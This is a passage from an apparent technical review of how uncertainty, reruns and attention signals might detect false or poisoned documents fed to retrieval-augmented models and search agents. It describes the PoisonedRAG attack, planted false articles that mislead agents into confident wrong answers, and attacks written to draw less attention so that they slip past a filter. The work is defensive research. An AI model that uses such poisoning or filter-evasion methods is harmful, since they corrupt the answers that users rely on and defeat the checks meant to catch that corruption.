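The researchers tested the idea on questions from the Natural Questions dataset, creating false passages by replacing the correct name with a random name of the same type. False passages tended to raise entropy at the answer's tokens and true passages lowered it, although the rise was less clear in two comparisons. The researchers located those tokens using the known true and false answers, but a detector running live would have to find the important tokens itself.

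CK-PLUG also needs different settings for each model, because small negative values are common. Its stricter test for handling them cannot work as printed, because it would require the entropy without the passage to be negative. The test was presumably meant to require that entropy at least double, triple or quadruple when the passage is added, depending on the model.

When CK-PLUG detects a conflict, it mixes the model's predictions from memory with the passage's influence. Detection matters because applying the mixture to every token damaged the answers. For Llama 2 7B, at the setting that relied most on the passage, 74.8% of answers contained either the true or the false name when CK-PLUG changed only the conflicting tokens, but only 30.7% did when it changed every token.

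In automatic mode, the weight on the model's memory is the entropy with the passage divided by the sum of the entropies with and without it. Because CK-PLUG intervenes only where the passage has raised entropy, memory always gets more than half the weight. This helps in the Montreal example but is a mistake when the passage is right and the model's memory is out of date. A false passage that lowers entropy triggers no correction.

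### Rerunning the search

The with-and-without comparison keeps the search fixed to isolate the effect of a few documents. Another approach is to vary the search and check whether the answer stays the same. Soudani, Zamani and Hasibi (2026) developed a method of this kind, called R²C, in *Uncertainty Quantification for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning*.

The agent first answers the question normally. The software then reruns part of the search with one of three changes, chosen at random:

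- It rewords a query.
- It has the model treat the information found so far as unhelpful, and search again.
- It has the model check its final answer against a summary of the documents, and resume searching if the answer fails.

The first two changes apply at a randomly chosen step, and the agent continues from there. Confidence is the share of reruns that end in the original answer. If the agent first answers Brindle and seven of ten reruns also end in Brindle, its confidence is 0.7.

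Soudani and colleagues compared R²C with other methods on five agent designs and three sets of 500 questions. The table gives the average AUROC for separating wrong answers from right ones and the average number of different documents the reruns retrieved.

| What changes between answers | AUROC | Different documents |
|---|---|---|
| Queries, reasoning or answer checks (R²C) | 0.82 | 24.7 |
| Everything after a random step | 0.77 | 16.4 |
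| The whole search, from the start | 0.74 | 15.4 |
| Only the final step, with the same documents | 0.71 | 5.8 |

Rewriting the final step from the same documents worked least well of the four. If a false page has misled the model, it may give the same wrong answer every time it rereads that page, while a new search might find a refutation. Measures based on token probabilities did even worse. Semantic entropy averaged 0.58, and an entropy computed from the probabilities of whole answers averaged 0.49, about the same as guessing. The test scored each answer once and did not compare scores with and without the documents, so changes in these measures could still be useful. But the scores themselves can be poor guides in multi-step searches.

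R²C cannot identify which document caused a problem. It could also miss a false page that ranks highly for every version of a query, as the false summaries in *DRNOISE* may. Soudani and colleagues searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and did not test planted pages. A sensible system would use reruns to decide whether to doubt an answer, and with-and-without comparisons to look for the page responsible.

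Reruns are slow, though they can be done in parallel. R²C reached an AUROC of about 0.77 with three reruns and around 700 generated tokens. The methods that restart the search, from the beginning or from a random step, needed ten reruns and about 1,700 tokens to do as well.

### Uncertainty lost between stages

In many agents, one component searches, another summarises the results, and a third writes the answer. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how uncertainty can be lost between these components. It uses the term "confidence laundering" for cases where one component passes an uncertain decision to the next as a clean query, summary or answer that looks more reliable than it is.

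In their example, an agent chooses among three search queries. In the confident case, it gives them probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02, for an entropy of 0.23 nats. In the uncertain case, the probabilities are 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and the entropy is 1.10 nats, close to the maximum for three options. The agent sends the same top query to the next component both times, so no estimate computed from that text alone can distinguish the two cases.

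Summaries of documents lose information in the same way. Shi and colleagues imagine an agent looking for the birthplace of the composer of *The Dark Knight*'s soundtrack. The search results name two composers, Hans Zimmer and James Newton Howard, but the summary states only that Zimmer composed the soundtrack and was born in Germany. A component that reads only the summary gets no sign that the question could refer to either composer.

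A with-and-without comparison can fail if it is made after a summary has replaced the documents. Suppose a summariser reads both the Orison review and the shipment records, finds the evidence evenly balanced, but writes "Orison met the requirements". If that sentence replaces the documents in the history, it will be in the context for both sets of answers at the next step. The system therefore has to measure uncertainty before summarising the documents and keep the result with the summary.

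A single number may not be enough to measure how a model's uncertainty changes when it reads documents. Shi and colleagues had Qwen-1.5B, a small model, answer questions using web search, and classed a question as uncertain if 20 sampled answers had high semantic entropy. They then tested how well a second component could predict that classification. Its AUROC was 0.62 when it was given only the final answer. Adding an uncertainty score raised this to 0.67, a written description of the doubt to 0.79, and Qwen's internal activations to 0.87.

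Commercial models usually don't expose their activations, so a written note is more practical. The test measured whether the second component could recover the first model's uncertainty, not whether the answers were wrong. If a false page had left the first model with no uncertainty, the second component would have had none to recover.

### Why the change can point the wrong way

Even a perfect measurement of uncertainty cannot reliably identify false documents, as an example with only two possible answers shows. The numbers below are illustrative, not experimental results.

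Suppose the model initially gives the truth odds of 9 to 1, which is a probability of 0.9. It then reads a false document that divides those odds by L. If L is 1, the document has no effect, and the larger L is, the more persuasive the document. The new odds are 9/L. With p as the probability of the truth, the entropy is

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

Entropy peaks at 0.69 nats when the odds are even. It is the same at 9 to 1 as at 1 to 9, because it measures how lopsided the odds are and not which answer they favour. Reading the document therefore raises entropy only if the new odds lie between those two values:

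1/9 < 9/L < 9, which means 1 < L < 81

The model starts to favour the false answer once L passes 9. Until L reaches 81, the model is still less certain than it was at the start, so the measurement gives a warning. Above 81, it is more certain of the false answer than it was of the true one, so the measurement misses the most persuasive false documents.

| Document | Probability of the truth | Entropy (nats) | Outcome |
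|---|---|---|---|
| False, fairly persuasive (L = 9) | 0.9 → 0.5 | 0.33 → 0.69 | Warning |
| False, very persuasive (L = 171) | 0.9 → 0.05 | 0.33 → 0.20 | No warning, though the answer flipped |
| True, corrects a mistaken belief | 0.1 → 0.5 | 0.33 → 0.69 | False alarm |

The fairly persuasive falsehood and the true correction produce the same entropies, so no entropy threshold can separate them. Real models can also behave like the model in the middle row. In an example from *LODESTAR* (2026), the misleading passage gave the lowest entropy of the ten passages.

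*The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) proves more generally that a fall in entropy does not imply a higher probability for the true answer. *PlugMem* (2026), a paper on agent memory, classifies retrieved memories by how they change both entropy and the probability of the right action. One category covers memories that raise entropy while making the right action more likely, as the true correction does. Another covers memories that make an agent more certain of a wrong action, which the paper describes as the most dangerous failure.

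Hu and colleagues point out that poisoned text can raise entropy, but that rewarding a fall in entropy could reward a model for becoming confidently wrong. So they trained their agent on the change in the probability of the known correct answer. This solves the problem in training, but a live agent does not have the correct answer.

The same limit affects Sun and colleagues' measure. If the model samples a one-token answer from its own probabilities, the average negative log-probability over many samples estimates the entropy. Longer answers complicate the arithmetic, but a model that confidently repeats a false passage will still usually score as more certain.

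The chance of a warning depends heavily on what the model believed beforehand. If the model starts with odds of O to 1 in favour of the truth, a false document raises its uncertainty, and so triggers a warning, only when 1 < L < O², where L is the likelihood ratio in favour of the false answer. At a starting probability of 0.99, the upper limit is 9,801. At 0.6, it is 2.25. At 0.5 there is no warning range, because any document that shifts the model's belief makes it more certain. If the model already leans towards the false answer, a false document only makes it more certain.

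This is a problem for search agents, because people often use search for questions the model cannot answer from memory, such as the question about new staff at the University of Hong Kong. A detector based on rising uncertainty is therefore most likely to work when memory or earlier documents already gave the model good grounds for the right answer.

Testing documents one at a time can catch some falsehoods that batch testing would miss. Suppose a search returns two copies of the same false claim, each with L = 10, and the model treats them as independent evidence. Read together, they divide the odds by 100, which is above the limit of 81, so entropy falls slightly, from 0.33 to 0.29. If the software adds them one by one, entropy rises from 0.33 to 0.69 and then falls to 0.29. The first copy triggers a warning, provided the software keeps that result after the second copy makes the model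 confident again.

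## Interpret the change when documents are irrelevant or contradict each other

If an agent has already read the shipment records, a rise in its uncertainty after reading the Orison review is a useful warning, because the review conflicts with good evidence. Such warnings are worth acting on only if helpful pages lower the model's uncertainty and irrelevant pages leave it unchanged. Helpful pages usually do lower it, but the effect of irrelevant pages is much less predictable.

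### High entropy and retrieval errors

The strongest support for the warning comes from *Beyond the Context Window* (Olufadewa, Adesina and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that uses entropy to decide when retrieved passages are not enough. One model begins an answer from the passages, and the system averages the model's token entropy over the first 30 tokens. If the average exceeds 1.2, the system discards the draft and has a second model read the full documents instead.

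Across 2,000 answers to questions about financial regulatory filings, entropy and hallucination had a correlation of 0.85. Of the answers with entropy below 0.6, 94% were factually grounded, while 72% of those above 1.8 were hallucinated. Of 100 high-entropy failures inspected, 67 came from the kind of retrieval error a detector should catch, in which the top passage was related to the question but contradicted the facts.

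The design makes the result look like stronger evidence for detection than it is. The researchers included misleading passages chosen to trigger high entropy, so such passages were likely to turn up behind high-entropy failures. They also inspected only those failures, which shows how many came from bad passages but not how many bad passages raised entropy. An answer that confidently repeated a false passage would have had low entropy and been left out of the sample. Because the study did not measure entropy without the passages, a high value could also mean that the question was hard.

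The correlation of 0.85 may also make entropy look more reliable than it is for a single answer, because it may describe averages over groups of answers. If all the answers had fallen into the low and high ranges, with hallucination rates of 6% and 72%, the correlation between range and hallucination for individual answers could not have exceeded about 0.7.

The system saved money with little loss of accuracy. On LongBench v2, a benchmark of long documents, it scored 56.9% while sending only 18.2% of queries to the expensive model. Reading everything scored 58.4%, and using the passages alone scored 41.2%. But to gain 15.7 points over the passages alone from 18.2% of queries, about six in seven of those queries would have to change from wrong to right, which is a lot for a model that gets 58% right overall. The 18.2% may leave out queries that a separate classifier sent straight to the expensive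 model, in which case part of the gain is unrelated to entropy.

### When every document is unhelpful

*Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested irrelevant documents more directly. The study gave open models of about 7 billion parameters simple factual questions with no documents, ten unhelpful documents, or one helpful document among nine unhelpful ones. The unhelpful documents closely matched the question in wording or meaning, as a real retriever's mistakes would.

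They measured calibration with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the model's confidence and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. At 90% confidence, the squared difference is 0.81 for a wrong answer and 0.01 for a right one, so lower scores are better. The table shows four of their nine estimates for the English questions.

| Source of the confidence score | No documents | Ten unhelpful | One helpful, nine unhelpful |
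|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that agree | 0.127 | 0.192 | 0.026 |
| Entropy over the answers | 0.126 | 0.305 | 0.030 |
| Stated confidence, one answer | 0.445 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Similarity between answers | 0.202 | 0.232 | 0.289 |

Unhelpful documents worsened the calibration of the two consistency-based estimates, while a single helpful document made it very good. The calibration of stated confidence improved even with unhelpful documents, though it was very poor to begin with. On the Chinese questions, unhelpful documents barely changed the share of answers that agreed (0.250 without documents, 0.261 with them).

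With only unhelpful documents, the models became less accurate on questions they had known, and their confidence spread over a wide range. Some answers became less certain, which could serve as a warning, but the models were overconfident overall. Adding one helpful document made them slightly underconfident on most questions, and adding ten more unhelpful documents then changed almost nothing. The same irrelevant page could therefore cause a false alarm in a search agent's first search but have no effect in its third, once the agent has found a helpful document.

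These scores leave out refusals, which also became more common. Qwen2.5 7B refused 2.7% of questions without documents and 36.3% with ten unhelpful ones. It refused 35.5% of the questions it knew well enough to answer.

Newer models can be even more sensitive to irrelevant documents. In *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, Yeh and Li (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B trivia questions it could answer from memory, each with one document retrieved for a different question. The model declined to answer 97.6% of the time and was right 1.7% of the time. The base model, which had not been trained to follow instructions, got 89.4% right with the same kind of document.

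Refusals can make a detector's uncertainty estimate too high or too low. If five of ten sampled answers amount to "the document does not say", they form a separate meaning, which raises semantic entropy. If all ten do, semantic entropy is zero, and a useless page appears to have made the model certain. A detector should therefore count refusals separately from answers.

Zhou and colleagues also used the uncertainty change itself in a rule for when a model should decline to answer. The rule uses the model's uncertainty without documents, and the change when they are added, to determine whether the model should answer from memory, answer from the documents or consider refusing. Compared with a single threshold on uncertainty, it raised the share of good outputs (right answers and proper refusals) from 43.7% to 52.3% for an unmodified model. The share of answerable questions that the model refused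 fell from 77.0% to 28.2%. Every document in the test was unhelpful, so the result shows that the uncertainty change can help a model fall back on its memory, but doesn't show whether it can tell a helpful document from an unhelpful one.

### Irrelevant text from the same field

The effect also depends on how irrelevant the page is. *From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) measured how different kinds of evidence affected the confidence of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o on science, trivia and arithmetic questions. The irrelevant evidence was text that belonged to another question in the same set. With this evidence, GPT-3.5's stated confidence on the science questions fell from 85.1% to 71.4%, and its accuracy fell from 67% to 53%. GPT-4o's confidence fell from 92.5% to 86.1%.

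When the irrelevant text came from a different field, with science and trivia questions paired with solutions to arithmetic problems and arithmetic questions paired with trivia, confidence, accuracy and calibration all moved back towards the values measured without evidence. A model asked about cell division may try to use a paragraph on photosynthesis but ignore a sum about apples. This makes detection harder, because a retriever selects text for its closeness to the question and so tends to return the kind that affects the model more.

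Yeh and Li compared random documents with distracting ones, which are on the subject of the question but do not help answer it. Random documents changed the model's internal activations more and caused more refusals. These results seem to conflict with the earlier ones, but both may be right, because the studies used different models and prompts, and a change in activations is not the same as a loss of confidence. Even so, together they rule out simply discounting a rise in uncertainty according to how far the page is from the subject.

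Yeh and Li also found that activations for random documents separated from the rest in fairly early layers. Those for distracting and relevant documents overlapped until much later and did not separate fully even in the last layer. A clear signal would be most useful for detecting distracting documents, since obviously irrelevant ones are easy to filter out by other means, but even the activations do not provide one.

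### Sources that contradict each other

Disagreement between sources does not always raise a model's uncertainty. Kim and colleagues took a text that supported the right answer and added negated versions of half its sentences. GPT-3.5's stated confidence on the science questions was 94.5% with this mixture, 94.3% with the original text, and 85.1% with no text. Its accuracy was also similar with the mixture (84.7%) and the original text (84.1%). GPT-4o behaved similarly. Even when there were as many contradicting sentences as true ones, confidence stayed high as long as all the true ones remained.

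The models were right to trust the true sentences, so their high confidence was justified. But a detector that relies on uncertainty rising when sources disagree would have missed the contradiction. The test was also fairly easy, because the true sentences led directly to the answer and the models already knew much of the science. An agent that has to piece together the truth from several records, as in *DRNOISE*, has less of this help.

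When Kim and colleagues replaced all the evidence with conflicting statements, GPT-3.5's confidence on the science questions fell by 2.4 points, compared with 13.7 points for irrelevant text. A threshold low enough to catch the conflicting statements would also have flagged the irrelevant text. For GPT-4o, confidence fell by 5.0 points with conflicting statements and 6.4 with irrelevant text, and on trivia questions conflicting statements had a slightly larger effect than irrelevant text.

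### Five rules for how uncertainty should move

*Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG* (Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi, 2025) sets out five axioms for how an uncertainty estimate should change when a model reads a document. In the paper's example, a model has to name Manchester United's stadium. If it answers "Old Trafford" both with and without a document that names Old Trafford, the estimate should be lower with the document. If it answers "Wembley" both times and the document contradicts this, the estimate should be higher.

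The study tested seven uncertainty estimates on Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, using three sets of about 3,000 factual questions. One is semantic entropy, and another is predictive entropy, the average negative log-probability of ten sampled answers. Two more are versions of these that give more weight to important words. The other three measure how similar the ten answers are to one another.

| Answer after reading | The document | Uncertainty should | What the estimates did |
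|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Supports it | Fall | Nearly all fell; predictive entropy rose for Llama 2 on TriviaQA |
| Same | Contradicts it | Rise | None rose significantly on any dataset; many fell |
| Different | Supports the new answer, contradicts the old | Fall | All fell |
| Different | Supports the old answer, contradicts the new | Rise | Most fell or did not change significantly; predictive entropy rose on TriviaQA |
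| Same | Has no bearing on it | Stay about the same | Often changed, more often upwards |

The uncertainty estimates fall when the rules say they should, but mostly fail to rise when they should. This makes them poorly suited to a warning system, which relies on rises. With Llama 2 and an ordinary retriever, semantic entropy rose in only 32% to 36% of the cases where the model kept a wrong answer, depending on the dataset. The best-known similarity score, which estimates the number of distinct meanings, rose in 7% to 24% of these cases.

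One weakness in this test is that Soudani and colleagues usually inferred a contradiction from a wrong answer, without checking what the retrieved document said. However, the pattern held when they used a language model to check for contradictions. It also held when they supplied a document known to contain the right answer. For Llama 2 on Natural Questions, semantic entropy fell from 5.57 to 4.84 in cases where the model stuck to its wrong answer.

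The uncertainty estimates seem to respond to the presence of a document as much as to its content. For Mistral on PopQA, a set of questions about lesser-known subjects, one of the similarity scores averaged 0.48 without a document, 0.05 with a randomly chosen document and 0.03 with the right one, so random text produced almost the whole fall. There were exceptions, such as predictive entropy on TriviaQA, which rose with random text.

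Part of this fall may come from a difference between the prompts. Only the prompt with a document included an instruction to answer in at most ten tokens. Short answers have less room to vary, so uncertainty could have fallen even if the document had been blank. The comparison between random and correct documents does not have this problem, because both used the same prompt.

When the answer stayed the same, however, random documents raised Llama 2's semantic entropy on all three datasets, for example from 3.86 to 4.16 on TriviaQA. A model that keeps its answer could often already answer the question correctly without documents. So irrelevant text can lower average uncertainty over all questions while raising it on the questions where a rise is supposed to be most informative.

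### Correcting the estimates

Soudani and colleagues propose to repair an estimate by multiplying it by a factor that depends on how well the document supports the answer:

corrected uncertainty = (k₄ − α) × uncertainty with the document

α = k₁ × agreement between the old and new answers + k₂ × support for the old answer + k₃ × support for the new answer

In the version that worked best, MiniCheck, a small fact-checking model, scores the support from 0 to 1. The weights k₁, k₂ and k₃ are 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90, and k₄ is 1.20. If the answer is unchanged and the document fully supports it, α is 1 and the uncertainty falls to a fifth of its original value. If the model switches from a supported answer to an unsupported one, α is 0.05 and the uncertainty grows by 15%.

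The correction made Llama 2's semantic entropy better at telling wrong answers from right ones. Its AUROC rose from 0.67 to 0.76 on Natural Questions, from 0.73 to 0.80 on TriviaQA and from 0.64 to 0.72 on PopQA. The gains for Mistral were smaller, and its AUROC fell slightly on TriviaQA. Because the correction puts nearly all its weight on support for the new answer, most of the improvement probably comes from checking the answer against the document, not from comparing the model before and after reading. The correction did little for cases where the document contradicts an unchanged answer. On two of the three datasets, it barely changed how often Llama 2's semantic entropy rose in those cases.

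The rules also assume that the document is true and does not contradict itself, but a search agent cannot assume either. Because of the second assumption, the rules do not cover disagreement between retrieved sources. When the document is false, they can move the uncertainty estimate in the wrong direction. If the false review makes an agent switch from Brindle to Orison, the document supports the new answer and contradicts the old one, so the rules call for lower uncertainty. The correction would then cut the estimate by 70%, reassuring the user even though the agent was fooled. If the agent resists the review and keeps answering Brindle, the rules call for higher uncertainty, which would warn the user about an agent that was not fooled.

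### Whether helpful documents raise confidence

A warning also works only if good documents don't trigger it. Yeh and Li compared the average log-probability of answers with and without relevant documents, using questions that the model answered correctly both ways. With the documents, all three models were significantly more confident on TriviaQA and on StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions need several steps of reasoning, but only Llama 4 was significantly more confident on PopQA.

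On Natural Questions, none of the models became significantly more confident when given a document that supported their correct answer. Llama 4 became less confident, by a margin that would have been significant in a test for a decrease. A detector that looks for a rise in uncertainty would therefore have tended to flag the supporting document.

In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) tested whether models respond differently to correct and incorrect text. For each TriviaQA question, they used a passage containing the answer, a copy with a wrong answer substituted, and an irrelevant passage. Irrelevant text alone lowered the accuracy of Llama 3 8B from 70.8% to 57.9%. They also checked, for each question, whether a confidence score was higher with the correct passage than with each of the other two. The figures below are averages over four small models.

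| Score | Correct passage above incorrect (%) | Correct passage above irrelevant (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, after answering | 19.9 | 65.9 |
| Stated confidence, before answering | 21.4 | 78.6 |
| Internal activations | 79.2 | 84.3 |

The models' stated confidence separated correct from irrelevant text reasonably well, but it did not separate correct from incorrect text. A tie counts as a failure, and models that give rounded figures will often state the same confidence for a correct passage and an incorrect one, so the 20% success rate does not mean that the models preferred false passages.

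The activation-based score did much better. It measures how closely the model's output matches the parts of the passage it attended to, and subtracts a measure of how much the model's stored knowledge contributed. The better result suggests that the model processes the two passages differently even when its stated confidence does not show it. However, the test always compared two passages for the same question, one of them known to be correct. A search agent that has just opened a page has no correct version to compare it with, and the 79% result does not give a threshold for judging a single page.

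### What a rise can mean

A false page and a true correction can raise entropy equally, as the earlier calculation with two possible answers showed, and an irrelevant page can raise it just as much. In each row of the table, an agent answers the supplier question ten times before reading a page and ten times after, and semantic entropy rises from 0.33 to 0.69. The counts are illustrative.

| What the agent read | Answers before | Answers after |
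|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant company history | 9 Brindle, 1 Orison | 5 Brindle, 5 refusals |
| A false review that contradicts the records | 9 Brindle, 1 Orison | 5 Brindle, 5 Orison |
| A true delivery record that corrects a mistake | 9 Orison, 1 Brindle | 5 Orison, 5 Brindle |

The irrelevant page is fairly easy to recognise if the agent looks at the answers as well as the entropy. The new answers are refusals, or sometimes a variety of names that the page does not mention. The agent can ignore the page and carry on searching.

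The agent cannot use the counts to distinguish the review from the delivery record, because each page moves the answers towards the firm it favours. It has to compare the page with its other sources or look for new ones. If it discarded every page that raised its uncertainty, it would discard both and keep answering Orison even in the case where that answer was wrong from the start.

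## Interpret the change when documents are false or poisoned

In the last example, the false review split the agent's ten answers evenly between Brindle and Orison, which is close to the best case for triggering a warning. A more persuasive review would have moved all ten answers to Orison, and semantic entropy would have fallen to zero. Experiments with false and planted documents suggest that this kind of collapse is common when the deception succeeds.

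### Right answers that turn wrong

In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026) measured a model's uncertainty on the same questions with no passage, a correct passage and a false one. They tested Fanar1-9b, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma3-12B on 2,000 questions from HotpotQA, which often requires facts from more than one passage, and 1,000 from Natural Questions. Each model answered every question 15 times in each condition. GPT-4.1 mini wrote the false passages and judged the answers.

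The researchers looked at questions that a model got mostly right on its own (more than 60% of answers correct) and mostly wrong with the false passage (fewer than 40% correct). On these questions, uncertainty fell for Qwen and Gemma, most sharply for Gemma. It should have risen, because the passage contradicted an answer the model usually got right on its own. Fanar's average uncertainty changed little, but its scores clustered more tightly around low values. Uncertainty also stayed about the same for a fourth model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B. Correct passages lowered uncertainty too, on questions the models had got wrong without help.

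This study used a different uncertainty estimate from the four described earlier. It is based on logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. For each token in the answer, it takes the K highest logits, a₁ to a_K, and computes

uncertainty = K / Σ(a_k + 1)

This uncertainty estimate treats higher logits as more evidence, so it can fall when token entropy does not. If the two highest logits are 20 and 18, the uncertainty is 2/40, or 0.050. If they are 30 and 28, it is 2/60, or 0.033. The odds between the two tokens are the same in both cases because they depend only on the difference between the logits. The main results also average uncertainty over only the ten tokens in each answer where it is lowest, so a conflict over a single name could easily go unnoticed.

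The prompt also made the models easier to deceive. It instructed models that had a passage to answer only from the sources provided, so a model that followed instructions would not answer from memory. Many real systems use similar prompts, and the researchers adapted theirs from Microsoft's documentation. But an agent told to check its sources against each other might react differently.

The study left out questions where the false passage split the answers roughly evenly or failed to mislead the model. Uncertainty may well have risen in some of those cases. The study therefore gives good evidence that a warning would miss many successful deceptions, but it does not show how often false passages raise uncertainty overall.

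Zhou, Medina and Chawla also trained a simple classifier on the model's hidden states, the numbers its layers compute while it writes, to predict whether an answer was correct. Their best version averages the hidden states of several tokens, such as the ones the model was least certain about. The table gives the AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones, averaged over the three models.

| Questions | Mean log-probability | Asking the model if its answer is true | Hidden-state detector |
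|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| TriviaQA | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Mathematics | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.77 |

The detector helped most on common misconceptions and hardly at all on trivia. These figures slightly overstate its performance, because the researchers tried several ways of choosing the tokens and reported the best. They also appear to have run this test without misleading passages, so it is unclear whether hidden states would reveal confident errors caused by false passages.

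### Poisoned answers that look more certain than clean ones

In *When Context Bites*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied documents written as attacks. They took questions from 2WikiMultihopQA, a benchmark that requires combining facts from several documents, and retrieved five Wikipedia documents for each question as a clean set. They made a poisoned set by replacing two of the five with documents from PoisonedRAG, a published attack that writes text to support a chosen wrong answer. Llama 3.1 8B answered each question ten times with each set.

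The poisoned answers were more certain by both kinds of measure. Their token probabilities were higher on average and varied less, and the ten poisoned answers resembled one another more closely than the ten clean ones did. A detector that flags uncertain answers would tend to flag the clean ones.

However, the warning discussed so far compares a model's uncertainty with and without documents, while Ren and colleagues compared two sets of documents. Write U₀ for the uncertainty without documents, U_c for the uncertainty with the clean set and U_p for the uncertainty with the poisoned set. They found that U_p was lower than U_c on average. Subtracting U₀ from both sides gives

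U_p − U₀ < U_c − U₀

So whatever the starting uncertainty was, the poisoned set must on average raise it less than the clean set does, or lower it more. The three illustrative examples below all use U_c = 0.5 and U_p = 0.4.

| Uncertainty without documents | Change with clean set | Change with poisoned set | Which sets raise uncertainty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | +0.20 | +0.10 | Both |
| 0.45 | +0.05 | −0.05 | Only the clean set |
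| 0.60 | −0.10 | −0.20 | Neither |

Because the baseline is missing, the results don't show whether poisoned documents raise or lower uncertainty, but the warning fails either way. In each row, any threshold that flags the poisoned set also flags the clean one. Individual questions can differ from the average, so some poisoned sets would still stand out, but on average the difference is in the wrong direction.

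The experiment doesn't establish that a detector should treat a large fall in uncertainty as suspicious, because the poisoned documents differed from the clean ones in two ways: they were false, and they stated an answer directly. A retriever's top five documents may contain only part of the evidence for a question that needs several facts, so the clean answers could have been less certain because the model had more work to do. Separating the two explanations would have required a third set, with two added documents that directly stated the correct answer. Relevant documents often raise confidence in correct answers, as Yeh and Li found, so a detector based on large falls would probably flag some of the best evidence an agent finds.

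Ren and colleagues also replaced documents instead of adding to them, which may have removed true evidence that would have conflicted with the false documents.

### Attention that concentrates on a few documents

Ren and colleagues found a better signal in the model's attention weights, which describe how strongly each token of the answer draws on each token of the input. For document k, with length L_k in tokens, they compute

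A_k = (1/L_k) × total attention from the answer's tokens to document k

Dividing by the length stops long documents from scoring highly just because they contain more tokens. Each document's share of attention is w_k = A_k / ΣA, and the document-level attention entropy is

H_doc = −Σ w_k ln w_k

If five documents each receive 20% of the attention, the entropy is 1.61, the maximum for five documents. If two poisoned documents receive 40% each and the other three share the remaining 20%, the entropy falls to 1.27. Ren and colleagues found this pattern and call it attention collapse.

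Their detector, D-SCAN, is a linear classifier that combines this entropy with other measures of how attention is spread across documents and tokens. With ten answers per question, its AUROC for separating poisoned sets from clean ones was 0.93 on 2WikiMultihopQA, 0.83 on HotpotQA and 0.91 on MuSiQue, another benchmark of multi-step questions. With a single answer, which takes little enough computation for normal use, the figures were 0.87, 0.80 and 0.88. When the researchers instead asked language models directly to identify poisoned sets, Llama 3.1 8B scored at most 0.54 and Qwen2.5-7B scored between 0.79 and 0.85.

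Attention across documents is only part of the explanation. Removing the document-level measures lowered the classifier's AUROC on 2WikiMultihopQA to 0.81. On HotpotQA, however, removing the token-level measures lowered it more (to 0.75) than removing the document-level ones (to 0.80).

D-SCAN also worked on attacks that failed to make the model give the attacker's answer, though it did better on successful ones. It is therefore more a detector of bad documents than of wrong answers.

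Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Stealth Lens*, found a similar pattern when one of ten passages was poisoned. They score each passage by how much attention its most-attended tokens receive as the model generates the answer. If the scores are too uneven, their filter removes the highest-scoring passage and checks again, up to a fixed number of removals. In a test on successful attacks, the system had to pick the poisoned set of passages from a pair. The unevenness of the scores identified it 78% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing.

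Both methods need attention weights, which providers of closed models do not usually share. For GPT-4o, Choudhary and colleagues instead computed the attention scores with a small open model, Mistral 7B. On one set of questions about recent news, the filter cut the success rate of the PoisonedRAG attack from 26.6% to 9.2%. It also lowered accuracy from 69.8% to 63.0% when there were no poisoned documents.

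An attacker who knows about the filter can write text that draws less attention. Choudhary and colleagues built such attacks, which succeeded in up to 35% of cases but required full access to the model and up to 10,000 seconds of computation per question.

A more ordinary weakness is that a single good source can look like an attack. Choudhary and colleagues assume that at least two genuine passages support the correct answer, and warn that if very few do, the filter may remove them. Search agents often have very few such passages. If only one retrieved page gives the number of new staff in Hong Kong for the right year, the model should concentrate on that page.

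### Agents that stay confident after reading a false article

Shah and Ozgur tested agents that could look for more evidence, which single-pass tests don't allow. They generated four artificial webs with thousands of articles, so they knew which claims were true, and made 43% of the sites low in credibility. They also removed questions that a strong model could answer without searching. In the adversarial condition, the software placed one false article, with invented statistics or studies, at the top of the first search's results. The true articles remained available, and the agents could search almost without limit.

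Each model attempted 587 questions ten times in each condition. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for ordinary search and the second is for search with the false article.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Mean tool calls | Calibration error (points) | Implied mean confidence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1 → 18.2 | 6.45 → 6.61 | 29.8 → 64.1 | 95 → 82 |
| o3 | 48.4 → 16.7 | 3.88 → 4.23 | 19.2 → 47.9 | 68 → 65 |
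| o1 | 39.0 → 8.4 | 1.83 → 1.86 | 34.4 → 64.6 | 73 → 73 |
| GPT-4o | 27.2 → 3.8 | 1.14 → 1.13 | 51.3 → 72.6 | 79 → 76 |

The last column is an estimate that assumes each model is overconfident at every level of confidence, so that its mean confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error. By this estimate, GPT-5's stated confidence fell by about 13 points while its accuracy fell by 47. The other three models lost between 23 and 32 points of accuracy, but at most about 3 points of confidence. GPT-5's drop in confidence might be large enough to provide a weak warning, but Shah and Ozgur did not test how well confidence separates misled runs from the rest.

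The agents did not respond to the false article by searching much more. In one run, GPT-4o made six tool calls, then answered a question about edge computing standards by citing standards that the false article had invented, and expressed high confidence. Longer searches could also fail. GPT-5 once made 162 tool calls and still put a series of regulatory events in the wrong order. People given a small sample of the questions answered 98% correctly with ordinary search and 93% with the false article, so the evidence needed to reject it was available.

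Shah and Ozgur suggest that the agents trusted the article because it ranked first. This is plausible, but they only reported results for the top position, so the article's content may have mattered as much as its rank. The choice of questions probably also contributed, because the agents could not have known the answers beforehand and the article therefore contradicted nothing in their memory. In the earlier two-answer calculation, a falsehood cannot raise the uncertainty of a model that starts out favoring neither answer. The models Shah and Ozgur tested are older, but *DRNOISE* found even larger losses in some newer ones.

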